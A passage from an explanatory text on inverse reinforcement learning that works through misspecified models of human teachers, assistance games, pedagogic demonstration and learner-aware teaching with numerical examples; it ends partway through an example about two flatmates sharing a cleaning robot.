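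Adams and colleagues name transfer to changed surroundings as a major advantage of IRL. Although the teacher's actual reward does transfer, the reward the program infers may not. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proves that none of the standard methods can guarantee the right behaviour after the transition probabilities change, even if their assumptions about the teacher are correct.

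In practice the inferred reward can still be good enough to help. Adams and colleagues describe a comparison by Piot and colleagues in which IRL clearly did better than copying when the transitions changed or the reward was simple. When the reward was complicated and the transitions stayed the same, estimating the reward mostly added error.

### The noisily optimal teacher

Every IRL method needs a model of how a teacher with a given goal behaves. Ng and Russell assumed that the teacher acts optimally. People make mistakes, so most later work assumes a noisily optimal teacher, who usually picks good actions and rarely picks very bad ones:

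P(a | s) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the total reward expected from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. β sets how reliable the teacher is. If one action is worth 1 point more than the only alternative, the teacher picks the better action 50% of the time with β = 0, 73% with β = 1 and 99.3% with β = 5. Maximum entropy IRL applies the same idea to whole runs.

The formula treats mistakes as independent accidents, so it can infer the wrong goal for the man who always puts bowls in the dishwasher facing up. Suppose the program considers two goals, clean bowls and bowls of grey water, and under each goal the right way to place a bowl is worth 1 point more than the wrong way. With β = 1, the formula predicts that a man who wants clean bowls will place a bowl facing up 27% of the time, and a man who wants grey water will do so 73% of the time. Each bowl he places facing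 up multiplies the odds in favour of grey water by 2.7, and after ten bowls the factor is about 22,000. Even if the program started with odds of a million to one against grey water, fourteen bowls would be enough to make it the more likely goal.

Psychologists have found many such consistent departures from the formula. For example, people tend to put too much weight on the immediate future. Someone may leave a pan to soak every evening, intending to wash it in the morning, and then put it off again. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list attempts to include this tendency and people's attitudes to risk in the model of the teacher. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model led to large errors in the inferred reward, and a more accurate model reduced them.

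### Separating goals from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a program can't learn a teacher's weaknesses and goals together from behaviour, however much it observes. They model a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all the person's skills, biases and false beliefs. The program observes only the resulting policy, π = p(R). For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects them, so behaviour alone can't rule out any goal. Whatever the robot does, some goal that fits the evidence would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

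All of the following explain the man's bowls, and everything else he does, equally well:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Sensible, but mistaken about bowls | Clean dishes are good |
| Does what the man does, whatever the reward | Zero everywhere |
| Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 point for each action the man takes, 0 for any other |
| Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 point for each action the man takes, 0 for any other |
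| The sensible planner applied to the reverse of its reward | Clean dishes are bad |

Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and they argue that it favours the wrong rows:

1. Any full explanation generates the man's policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy itself.
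2. The three middle rows need only the policy and a few extra lines of code, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be.
3. The sensible explanation has to specify which of his habits are mistakes and how large each mistake is. That takes a lot of information which the policy doesn't contain.
4. The last row reverses both parts of the sensible explanation, which takes hardly any extra code. Simplicity therefore can't reliably distinguish a goal from its opposite.

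The first, second and fourth steps are convincing. The third is weaker, and Armstrong and Mindermann support it mostly with qualitative evidence, such as disagreement between cultures, and even within one person over time, about what counts as rational. A long explanation can still be the shortest one that generates the behaviour. If the man's brain contains something like a wish for clean dishes and a false belief about bowls, a program that includes both might be the most compact description of what he does. The laws of physics are also complicated, yet few people conclude that a preference for simplicity is useless for finding them.

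But even if the sensible explanation were the shortest, the opposite one, in which the teacher has the reverse goal and acts against it, would be almost as short. In a program that picks the highest-scoring action, replacing "highest" with "lowest" and changing the sign of the reward leaves the behavior the same and changes only a few characters. A cleaning robot shouldn't rely on so small a difference to decide whether people like clean dishes.

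Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a program needs assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions, and behaviour can't supply them. People evidently share many of them, since they often agree about what someone was trying to do and where it went wrong. A neighbour who sees the man scowl at a bowl of grey water will assume that he didn't want it. This inference is reasonable, but it depends on already believing that people scowl at what they dislike.

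Noisy optimality is a normative assumption, but it may be accurate enough for tasks that people do well. One compromise is to start with this assumption and let a program adjust the planner to fit the data. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues ran into significant practical difficulties when they tried to learn the planner in 2019.

### How accurate the model has to be

No model of a person is exact, so it matters whether a small error in the model leads to only a small error in the inferred goal. Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors the standard models tolerate, given unlimited data. A program that assumes an optimal teacher tolerates none. One that assumes a noisily optimal teacher still finds the right optimal behaviour if the real teacher takes every action occasionally and the best actions most often. The man with the bowls doesn't meet this condition because his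 usual action is the wrong one. For the program to rank all policies correctly, including the mediocre ones, its model of the teacher can be wrong only about β.

None of the models tolerates an error in the discount factor γ or the transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate initially presumed that nearly correct values would still lead to a similar reward, but two years later they proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) that this is not guaranteed. They measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, when two functions rank all policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in reverse. Any error in γ or the transition probabilities, however small, makes it impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5.

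The reason is that some very large changes to a reward function don't affect behaviour. Give every state s a number Φ(s) and change the reward for moving from s to s′ as follows:

new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The robot gains γΦ when it enters a state and loses Φ one step later. Discounting that loss by γ makes the two cancel. Suppose Φ is 1,000 when the mug is in the rack and 0 otherwise, and the program assumes γ = 0.90. If the correct value is 0.91, each step the mug spends in the rack leaves a net 900 − 910 = −10 points, before further discounting. That can outweigh the 10 points for putting it there. Because Φ can be arbitrarily large, even a tiny error in γ can cause this problem.

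Small differences in the teacher's behaviour can be just as misleading. If β = 1, a teacher who prefers the left-hand rack by 0.001 points uses it 50.025% of the time, and one who prefers the right-hand rack by the same amount uses the left one 49.975% of the time, so a robot could mistake one preference for its opposite. That mistake is harmless if the teacher really is nearly indifferent, but a very clumsy teacher with a strong preference could produce the same nearly even split.

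These are worst-case results, so they don't show how often real programs go this wrong. The example with Φ needs a strange reward function that gives and takes away hundreds of points, and a program limited to simple rewards might never arrive at it. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the rewards could remove some of the problem cases, provided the restriction doesn't exclude the true reward. They also suggest that a less strict measure of distance might allow weaker guarantees.

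The results also matter less if the aim is only to imitate. Abbeel and Ng's robot can infer the wrong reward and still do about as well as its teacher in the teacher's kitchen. A wrong reward causes problems when the robot relies on it somewhere else or uses it to decide that the teacher made a mistake, which is also when knowing the teacher's goal would be most useful.

### When the robot lacks a feature

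The right goal may also be missing from the robot's candidates because the robot has no way to represent it. A robot without a microphone can't learn that its owner wants the dishes cleared quietly, however many quiet demonstrations it records.

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, measure how much this can matter. As in feature matching, the teacher's reward is w · φ(s), and they scale w to length 1. The learner sees only A·φ(s), where A is a matrix that may drop or blend some features. The teaching risk is

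ρ(A; w) = max of w · v, over all v with Av = 0 and length at most 1

Each v in this formula is a feature change that the learner can't detect, so ρ is the most reward that an undetectable change of length 1 can add or remove. Suppose the owner's weights are 0.8 for mugs in the rack and 0.6 for quiet. Then ρ is 0.6 for a robot that can't hear and 0 for one with a microphone.

If the learner matches the teacher's feature totals to within ε, as far as it can see them, Haug and colleagues guarantee that

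difference in true reward < ε/σ + ρ · D

D is the largest distance between the feature totals of any two policies. σ measures how much A shrinks the differences the learner can detect, and it equals 1 if the learner simply sees some features and misses others. With ε = 0.1 and D = 5, the robot without a microphone could fall short of its teacher by up to 3.1 points, and the robot with a microphone could fall short by at most 0.1.

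In their own example, five cells in a row have rewards proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the learner recognises only the middle one. The teacher walks to the right-hand end and moves back and forth between the two best cells. A learner that does the same at the left-hand end spends just as much time in the middle cell, so by its own measure it matches the teacher perfectly, but it collects the worst rewards available. The teaching risk is 1, the maximum. It falls to 0.77 if the learner can also recognise the right-hand cell, and to 0.45 if it can recognise both ends. A teacher who knows what the learner can't recognise may therefore do better to stay near the middle, where the demonstration earns less reward but the worst misunderstanding does less harm.

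In simulated grids with 100 features, learners often did well even when the teaching risk was fairly high, so the guarantee is much more cautious than it needs to be. Their performance became more predictable as the risk fell. Haug and colleagues also tested a program that repeatedly gives the learner whichever available feature reduces the risk most. It did clearly better than adding features at random, and nearly as well as a much slower method that simulated the learner's training with each feature. An engineer could use teaching risk to decide which sensor to add, but only with a good idea of the true weights, so a robot that is still trying to find those weights can't calculate its own risk.

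The learner can, however, detect that its teacher seems to be acting strangely. Haug and colleagues prove that, under mild technical conditions, a teaching risk above zero makes the teacher's best behaviour look suboptimal under every reward the learner can represent. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses this kind of mismatch as a warning. The robot estimates β together with the goal rather than fixing it in advance, and if β is low for every goal it knows, that is evidence that a feature is missing.

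Suppose a person keeps pushing a robot's arm down because mugs should stay close to the table, but the robot has no feature for height above the table. It knows two possible goals, and for each it can calculate the cost of three things the person might do:

| Goal | Push down | Push left | Don't push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep away from the laptop | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Take the shortest path | 2 | 2 | 0 |

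The probability of each option is proportional to exp(−β · cost). With β fixed at 1, a push down has a probability of 3.5% under the laptop goal and 10.7% under the shortest-path goal. Both goals explain the push badly, but it is about three times as likely under the shortest-path goal, so after five pushes the robot favours that goal by about 260 to 1, even though the person never meant it.

With β = 0, each option has a probability of one third under either goal. This makes the five pushes 300 times as likely as they are under the shortest-path goal with β = 1. A robot that estimates β will therefore lower its estimate, and with β near 0, the pushes barely change the probabilities it assigns to the two goals. It can then ask the person what they want instead of acting on a bad guess.

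Bobu and colleagues tried the method on a seven-joint robot arm, using both demonstrations and physical corrections. They warn that a robot with many features can nearly always find some goal that fits a single correction fairly well, and may then mistake a missing feature for a slightly clumsy teacher. The robot would need many varied corrections before none of its goals fit. A low β is also ambiguous, because a person pushing at random produces one too. Five pushes in the same direction suggest a missing feature, but β alone doesn't identify it.

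### Settling the goal with words

Asking the teacher is often the simplest way to find out what they meant. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang and colleagues combine demonstrations with short instructions. A robot arm carries a mug past a person, a laptop and a table, and 19 numbers describe the positions of all of these and the gripper's orientation. If the teacher takes a detour around the laptop, the robot can't tell whether the goal was to avoid the laptop, approach the person or move in a curve, unless the teacher also tells it to stay away from the laptop.

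People often leave out part of an instruction, so the method has a step for completing it:

1. A language model receives the instruction, the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points. If the teacher says only "Stay away", the model looks for an object that would explain the difference between the two paths.
2. A language model marks which of the 19 numbers matter for the completed instruction.
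3. The program learns a reward function by maximum entropy IRL, with an added penalty whenever a number that doesn't matter changes the reward.

For each state, the penalty is

Σ (1 − mⱼ) · |r(s with number j changed at random) − r(s)|

where mⱼ is 1 if number j matters and 0 if it doesn't. If the instruction concerns only the laptop, and changing the person's position moves the reward from 3.0 to 3.4, the program pays a penalty of 0.4. It can still use a number that the language model wrongly marked as irrelevant if the demonstrations give it enough reason to. Deleting those numbers altogether worked poorly with the language model's marks, which contained errors.

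In simulation, an earlier method that used the instructions only as an extra input needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to perform as well. Hwang and colleagues also tested the reward functions on 1,200 demonstrations that two experts gave by guiding a real robot arm. When the program used its reward function to choose among the recorded paths, it lost 44.8% less reward than the earlier method did.

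Completing instructions was less reliable. With six simple preferences, the language model's suggestions included the right instruction 76.4% of the time. About 71% of the numbers it marked as relevant were in fact relevant, compared with 53% when it worked from the incomplete instruction and 79% when the instruction was clear from the start.

Language helps the robot choose only among goals it can already represent. That would have been enough for the mug under the window, but "Quietly, please" doesn't help if none of the 19 numbers measures noise. A language model could at least report that nothing on the list fits. The method also treats the difference between the demonstration and the shortest path as a sign of what the teacher cares about. If the teacher swung wide because the arm was awkward to guide, or exaggerated the detour to make the point clearer, the robot may learn to keep much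 further from the laptop than anyone wants.

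## Teachers who demonstrate in order to teach

A teacher might exaggerate the detour when showing a robot how to carry a mug around a laptop. The teacher and the robot's owner both want the mug carried safely, but the robot may still learn the wrong thing because it expects the teacher to move as they would when not teaching. Telling teachers to behave naturally doesn't fully solve this. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proved that natural behaviour isn't always the best demonstration, even when the teacher and the robot have exactly the same objective.

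### The assistance game

Their model is the assistance game, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). A person and a robot act in the same surroundings, and at each step both receive the reward

R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)

Here s is the state, aᴴ is the person's action, aᴿ is the robot's action, and θ is one or more numbers describing what the person wants. The next state depends on both actions, and γ discounts later rewards as before. Both players know at the outset how likely each θ is, but only the person knows its actual value. Both see the state and each other's actions.

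A robot can be scored by the person's reward without taking on the person's desires. If it watches someone make coffee every morning, it should learn to bring them coffee, not to want coffee itself. The shared score also gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, without the designer adding either as a separate aim.

Learning from demonstration is an assistance game with two phases. In the learning phase, the person and the robot take turns acting, and the robot updates its belief, the probability it gives to each possible θ. In the deployment phase, the robot acts alone and receives no further information about θ, so its best policy is the one that would be optimal for the average θ under its belief.

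The demonstration-by-expert assumption is that a person demonstrating a task takes the action with the highest immediate reward and ignores its effect on the robot's belief. If so, the robot's best response is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked whether demonstrating this way is also the person's best response to a robot that uses IRL.

### Paperclips and staples

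Their counterexample has one action in each phase. The person can make two items, either two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. With p paperclips and q staples, the reward is

θp + (1 − θ)q

where θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An expert makes two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above, and makes one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5.

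A robot that expects an expert and sees two staples concludes that θ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25. Making 90 staples would then earn 90 · 0.75 = 67.5 points, while making 50 of each item would earn 50, so it makes 90 staples. If it sees two paperclips, it makes 90 paperclips by the same reasoning. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is 0.5. Ninety of either item would then earn 45 points, so it makes 50 of each.

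Suppose the person slightly prefers staples, with θ = 0.49:

| The person makes | Points | The robot makes | Points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.00 |
| Two paperclips | 0.98 | 90 paperclips | 44.1 | 45.08 |

The expert's choice scores 0.02 points more in the learning phase but 4.1 points less in deployment. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot infers that θ is exactly 0.5, which is slightly wrong, but it then takes the right action.

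The same comparison gives the whole range in which one of each is best. Below θ = 0.5, expert behaviour earns 2(1 − θ) + 90(1 − θ) = 92(1 − θ) in total, while one of each always earns 51. One of each is therefore better when

92(1 − θ) < 51, or θ > 41/92 ≈ 0.446

For θ above 0.5, the expert total is 92θ, which is less than 51 when θ < 51/92 ≈ 0.554. So the person should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92. The robot's best replies stay the same even if it accounts for this, because the average θ in that range is still 0.5.

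The example proves that expert demonstrations can be the wrong ones, but teaching raises the total only from 69 points to about 69.3, averaged over all values of θ.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a clearer benefit in a simulated navigation task. A simulated person steered a robot around a grid for the first half of each run. The robot then started from a random cell and steered itself, using a reward function it had inferred by maximum entropy IRL. The reward was a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features, each measuring closeness to a fixed point, and the team tried 500 random sets of weights.

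Finding the best demonstration exactly would have taken too much computation, so the simulated teacher chose the path τ that maximised

φ(τ) · θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

φ(τ) lists the path's feature totals, and φ_θ lists the totals the robot would expect on average from a person with weights θ. The number η sets how much informing the robot counts compared with earning reward. Suppose one spot is worth 1 point a step and another 0.9, and the robot expects a person with these preferences to spend six steps at the better spot and four at the other. Staying at the better spot for all ten steps earns 10 points but differs from the expected totals by 4 on each feature, so it scores 10 − 32η. Splitting the time six to four earns 9.6 points with no difference. If η is above 0.0125, the teacher visits both spots.

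In the illustrated example, the expert went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. The teaching path visited both good areas. Across the 500 sets of weights, the robot clearly did better with teaching paths than with expert ones, whether there were 3 features or 10. It lost less reward through its mistakes and inferred the reward function better by two measures.

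The teaching paths worked best when the robot expected a moderately noisy teacher. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration, and one that expects perfect behaviour can't distinguish the many reward functions that share a best path. However, the simulated teacher knew how the robot would interpret each path, which few real teachers do.

### How people show a task

Without knowing how the learner works, people still change their behaviour when they want to be understood. The main evidence comes from Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026), in *Showing versus Doing*, a conference paper from 2016 that went online again in October 2026. They describe showing in three steps:

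1. A person who is only doing the task takes each path with a probability P(path | goal), given by the noisily optimal model.
2. An observer who expects this works out P(goal | path) by Bayes' rule.
3. A person who is showing the task takes each path with a probability proportional to P(goal | path)^α, where α sets how strongly the person favours clear paths.

Suppose someone carrying a plate to the left-hand cupboard is equally likely to go up the middle of the kitchen or along the left wall. People heading for the right-hand cupboard take the same middle route 10% of the time and the left-wall route 1% of the time. If both cupboards are equally likely, an observer is 83% sure the person is heading for the left-hand cupboard after seeing the middle route, and 98% sure after seeing the wall route. Someone demonstrating how to take the plate to the left-hand cupboard therefore chooses the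 wall route 54% of the time with α = 1, and 84% of the time with α = 10.

In the first experiment, 59 people moved around an on-screen grid with three possible goals. Half earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, and the others earned one based on how well a partner would do after seeing their moves. For the two goals where the model predicted a difference, people showing a partner took the clearer path an average of 1.82 times per goal, compared with 1.05 for those only doing the task. The people showing a partner also swerved more often on the way to the third goal, which the model hadn't predicted.

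The second experiment had 58 participants and a harder lesson. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or lose the player 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. White tiles were always safe, and the goal was worth 10 points. All participants knew which colours were safe. Those in the showing group also earned the points a learner would collect on a different grid after watching them.

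| Average per person | Doing | Showing |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of coloured tiles visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of visits to coloured tiles, after the first one | 82% | 87% |
| Returns to an earlier square | 0.10 | 1.38 |

People in the showing group walked over safe colours when white tiles were available, and went back and forth between them. Ho and colleagues gave the recordings to a standard IRL program, which assumes that people are only doing the task. It recovered the true reward function more accurately from the showing group's recordings, so a robot may benefit from teaching even if it isn't programmed to recognise it.

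The two groups earned about the same number of points, because extra steps on safe tiles didn't lower the score. With a real robot, extra movement takes time. A behaviour-cloned robot would also copy the movement. If a teacher walked in circles on a safe rug, an IRL program might learn that the rug is safe, while a cloned robot might learn to walk in circles.

How people teach also depends on whether they think the robot is learning. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 studies of people teaching robots. In some, the robot followed a script and learned nothing, but its gaze and apparent responsiveness still led teachers to exaggerate their actions and adjust their timing.

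### Whether the robot should expect to be taught

If people choose actions that are informative, a robot could take this into account when it interprets those actions. Fisac, Gates and colleagues proposed such a robot in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017). They call it pragmatic, whereas a literal robot interprets actions as if people were only doing the task.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, warn that pragmatic robots can draw conclusions that are too strong. In their example, a robot watches a person to find out whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a person who isn't teaching uses the grass or the pavement equally often, but a person who is teaching always uses the grass. Suppose the robot starts at 50% and sees the person take the pavement. A literal robot lowers the probability that grass is allowed to

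0.5 · 0.5 / (0.5 · 0.5 + 0.5 · 1) = 1/3

A pragmatic robot lowers it to zero, which leaves the robot certain of something that may be false if the person just happened to take the pavement. If the person was teaching, a literal robot is only less sure than it could be, and it can still ask.

Milli and Dragan rank the four possible pairings. Let U be the shared payoff, H₀ a person who is only doing the task, and R₀ the literal robot. H₁ is a person who has adapted to R₀ by teaching, and R₁ is the pragmatic robot. Then

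U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

- The first inequality holds because R₁ is the best response to a teaching person.
- The second holds because a person who adapts to the literal robot does at least as well with it as before.
- The third holds because R₀ is the best response to a person who isn't teaching.

A literal robot with a teaching person therefore does at least as well as a pragmatic robot with a person who isn't teaching. Milli and Dragan conclude that the literal robot is safer. The ranking supports this if the designer wants the worst outcome to be as good as possible, but it doesn't show which wrong assumption lowers the payoff more. If the four payoffs were 10, 5, 4 and 3 points, treating a teaching person as literal would lose 5 points and treating a literal person as teaching would lose 1. With equal numbers of both kinds of people, the pragmatic robot would average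 6.5 points and the literal one 4.5.

Their experimental evidence doesn't have this gap. They ran both robots on the recordings from Ho and colleagues' second experiment and checked how often each inferred the right reward function. The literal robot did slightly better even with people who were trying to teach, though the difference could be due to chance. The pragmatic robot did better with simulated people who followed the teaching model exactly, so the problem was that real people departed from the model.

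One reason is that not everyone in the showing group taught the way the model describes. The teaching model was the better fit for only 70.0% of them. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pragmatic robot was still more accurate than the literal one, so the mixture explains only part of its poor result with real people.

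Milli and Dragan also gave the pragmatic robot a mixed model of people that predicted the demonstrations much better, but the robot inferred goals no better than before. They show with a small example that better predictions can even make inference worse. The example has two goals and nine recordings, three of which are ambiguous. One model makes the nine recordings four times as likely as another does, but it gives the correct goals for the three ambiguous recordings a joint probability of 12.5%, while the other model gives them 14.8%.

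That example relies on the robot treating the goals as equally likely when one was twice as common. With the right starting probabilities, the model that better predicts people's behaviour also better infers their goals. Even so, a model can gain accuracy by predicting things that have nothing to do with the goal, such as how long people pause. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) reports more encouraging experiments, in which the error in the inferred reward consistently fell as the model came closer to real behaviour, across several human biases and environments.

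### When literal interpretation leaves the person no way out

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, defend pragmatic robots as easier for people to steer. In their example, a person and a robot take turns building a shape from four blocks, two of which are already stacked. A wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, and a tall one needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns a point and each wrong block loses one.

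Suppose the robot starts with a 25% probability that the person wants the wide shape. The person puts a block at the side. Someone who wants the wide shape has to do this, and someone who wants the tall one does it half the time, so a literal robot raises the probability to

0.25 · 1 / (0.25 · 1 + 0.75 · 0.5) = 40%

This is below 50%, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person starts with a block on top instead, the robot adds one at the side, which also completes the tall shape. The person can't get the wide shape whatever they do, as is the case whenever the robot's initial belief is below one third. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this an inference ceiling, because even a perfectly rational person can't raise the robot's belief any higher with one action.

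A pragmatic robot infers that someone who wanted the tall shape would have put the block on top, where its meaning would be clear, so a block at the side must mean the wide shape. The robot reaches this conclusion whatever it believed beforehand, unless it had already ruled out the wide shape. Signaling this way loses no points, since either shape still earns the full 2.

If a quarter of people want the wide shape, the robots complete the right shape this often:

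| | Person who isn't signalling | Person who signals |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 75% | 75% |
| Pragmatic robot | 62.5% | 100% |

Here the pragmatic robot is better on average if more than a third of people signal. The lower left entry shows the failure Milli and Dragan warn about, because half the people who want the tall shape put their block at the side without intending a signal. But a person who gets the wrong shape from the pragmatic robot can learn to signal next time, whereas nothing they do with their first block will change the literal robot's choice. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac checked their result by calculation, not with people, and their guarantee covers only games in which signalling loses no points. This excludes the paperclip game, where it loses 0.02 points.

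People and robots could also develop signals over many rounds. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give the first efficient methods with a guarantee for this. The problem is hard because there are so many possible conventions. With ten goals and ten actions each for the person and the robot, there are 10²⁰ pairs of policies. Over enough rounds, their methods achieve on average at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward that the best fixed pair would get. They prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share in every game unless the problem classes RP and NP are the same, and most computer scientists believe they are different. In their solution, the person changes policy rarely and the robot adapts quickly. The guarantee requires the person to follow an algorithm too, so it applies more directly to two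 programs than to a person and a robot.

### Teaching when demonstrations are scarce

*Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022) tested teaching and interpretation together, using simulated robot arms as both teacher and learner. The task had three blocks and 35 goals. Suppose a red block and a green block are close together, a blue one is further away, and the goal is to have blue next to green. Moving the blue block to the other two leaves it unclear whether blue should be near green or near red, whereas moving the green block to the blue one makes the goal clear.

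The researchers trained one teacher only to reach goals and gave another an extra reward whenever it could infer its own goal from its movements. The second teacher inferred its goals correctly from 95.6% of its demonstrations, compared with 83.4% for the first. In situations chosen to be ambiguous, the second teacher gave demonstrations that fitted both goals 9% of the time, compared with 64% for the first.

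These figures describe teachers interpreting themselves. Separate learners, which also practised on their own, found it harder:

| Teacher and learner | Goals inferred, 100 demonstrations per goal | Goals reached, 100 per goal | Goals inferred, 1,000 per goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary teacher, literal learner | 30.9% | 50.2% | 75.3% |
| Ordinary teacher, pragmatic learner | 61.3% | 84.8% | 76.0% |
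| Teaching teacher, literal learner | 49.6% | 62.7% | 80.0% |
| Teaching teacher, pragmatic learner | 69.2% | 89.4% | 84.7% |

Clear demonstrations helped both kinds of learner, but most of the advantage over the ordinary pair disappeared with ten times as many demonstrations. The pragmatic learner's success doesn't contradict Milli and Dragan, because this learner had no model of a person teaching and was "pragmatic" only in that it practised making its own goals recognisable. The teacher also told the learner after each demonstration whether it had inferred the right goal.

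### Training people to suit the learner

Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier to teach instead of having them guess at people's teaching strategies. Another option is to train the teachers. In *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026) began with simulated demonstrations that all completed the task. A cloned policy trained on 30 consistent demonstrations succeeded at grasping in 87.5% of trials. Success fell to 10% when the demonstrations varied in path, and to 2.5% when they varied in gripper angle or timing.

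They then split 20 beginners into two groups. One group practised with a headset that displayed a corridor for the hand to follow, the correct gripper angle and a speed bar. The other practised the same number of times without these aids. Neither group had the aids when recording the demonstrations for the robot. The table gives the robot's average success rate after training on each group's demonstrations.

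| Task | Guided group | Unguided group |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting a prism, before practice | 14% | 17% |
| Lifting a prism, after practice | 75% | 15% |
| Lifting a cube, before practice | 22% | 22% |
| Lifting a cube, after practice | 91% | 25% |
| Putting two objects in a bowl in order | 55% | 0% |
| Reaching round an obstacle, two months later | 48.5% | 24.5% |
| Picking up five kinds of fruit, two months later | 84.6% | 45.6% |

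People learned almost nothing about teaching this robot from practice alone, even though they completed the task every time. The guided group had practised only on the prism, so they learned something more general than one movement. With ten people per group and a single type of learner, the exact percentages may not apply to other systems, but the differences are too large to attribute to chance.

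The guided group learned to be consistent, whereas Ho and colleagues' participants helped an IRL program by wandering over more kinds of tile. Variation makes it harder to learn from 30 examples what to do in each situation, which is what cloning a policy requires, but it can help an IRL program by providing evidence that rules out other goals. For the same reason, *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) varies the surroundings as well as the demonstrations. Its program picks the surroundings and questions that rule out the most reward functions, and this gave better results in new surroundings than an even spread of lessons did.

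### Learners with preferences or limits of their own

A robot may understand a demonstration perfectly and still be unable to follow it, or be programmed not to. Suppose the manufacturer has forbidden a robot to handle glass. Its owner values each cleared glass at 1 point and each cleared mug at 0.9, so she demonstrates by clearing ten glasses and no mugs. A robot that matches her feature totals (the numbers of glasses and mugs cleared) as closely as its rule allows will clear neither and score 0 points. If she had cleared ten mugs instead, the robot would have copied her and scored 9 points.

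Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Learner-aware Teaching*, call the owner's first approach learner-agnostic and the second learner-aware. The benefit of being aware is

(highest reward within the learner's limits) − (reward of the permitted behaviour closest to the best unrestricted demonstration)

This difference is 9 − 0 = 9 points for the mugs and glasses. It cannot be negative, because the behaviour in the second term is also within the learner's limits.

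Simulated learners collected objects on a 10-by-10 grid. Stars were worth 1 point, pluses 0.9 and dots 0.2. Some learners strongly preferred, but were not required, to avoid coloured markers, which lay near the stars and pluses. The table gives the average reward over ten random grids.

| What the learner avoids | Agnostic teacher | Aware teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.99 | 8.00 |
| Green markers within one cell | 0.01 | 7.20 |
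| Also green within two cells, and yellow in the same cell | 0.01 | 4.86 |
| Also yellow within one cell | 0.01 | 3.15 |
| Also yellow within two cells | 0.00 | 1.30 |

The agnostic teacher demonstrated how to reach the stars regardless of the learner, so learners that avoided the stars learned almost nothing about the other objects. The aware teacher demonstrated the best behavior that each learner's constraints allowed.

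A teacher who doesn't know the robot's limits can discover them by watching what it does after each lesson. Tschiatschek and colleagues propose two ways to do this for learners with firm limits. In the first, the teacher keeps a list of what the robot might be able to do and demonstrates the best behaviour on it. If the robot does something else, the teacher assumes it came as close as it could and crosses off everything that would have been closer to the demonstration. In the glasses example, one failed lesson rules out clearing any glasses, so the next lesson is about mugs. In the second, the teacher demonstrates something slightly better than what the robot did last time.

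Both methods came close to the results of a fully informed teacher within a few rounds. They also beat a cautious teacher who assumed from the start that the learner had every limit in the experiment. But the simulated teacher could measure the learner's feature totals exactly, and the learner always came as close to the demonstration as it could. If a real robot leaves the glasses on the table, its owner has to work out whether it isn't allowed to touch them, can't grip them or has misunderstood what she wants.

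## Several teachers who want different things

If a robot serves only one person, that person has no reason to mislead it about what they want. When two people share a robot, it can't do everything both of them want, so its designer may have it maximize the sum of their interests. Either person can then give their own wishes more weight by overstating them.

Suppose Ruth and Dan share a flat and a cleaning robot. Ruth wants the robot to spend 20% of its time on the kitchen, and Dan wants 60%. Each cleans the flat for a week while the robot watches, and the robot then copies the average share of time they spent on the kitchen.

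| Ruth shows | Dan shows | The robot does | Ruth's distance from her ideal | Dan's distance from his |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 20 points |
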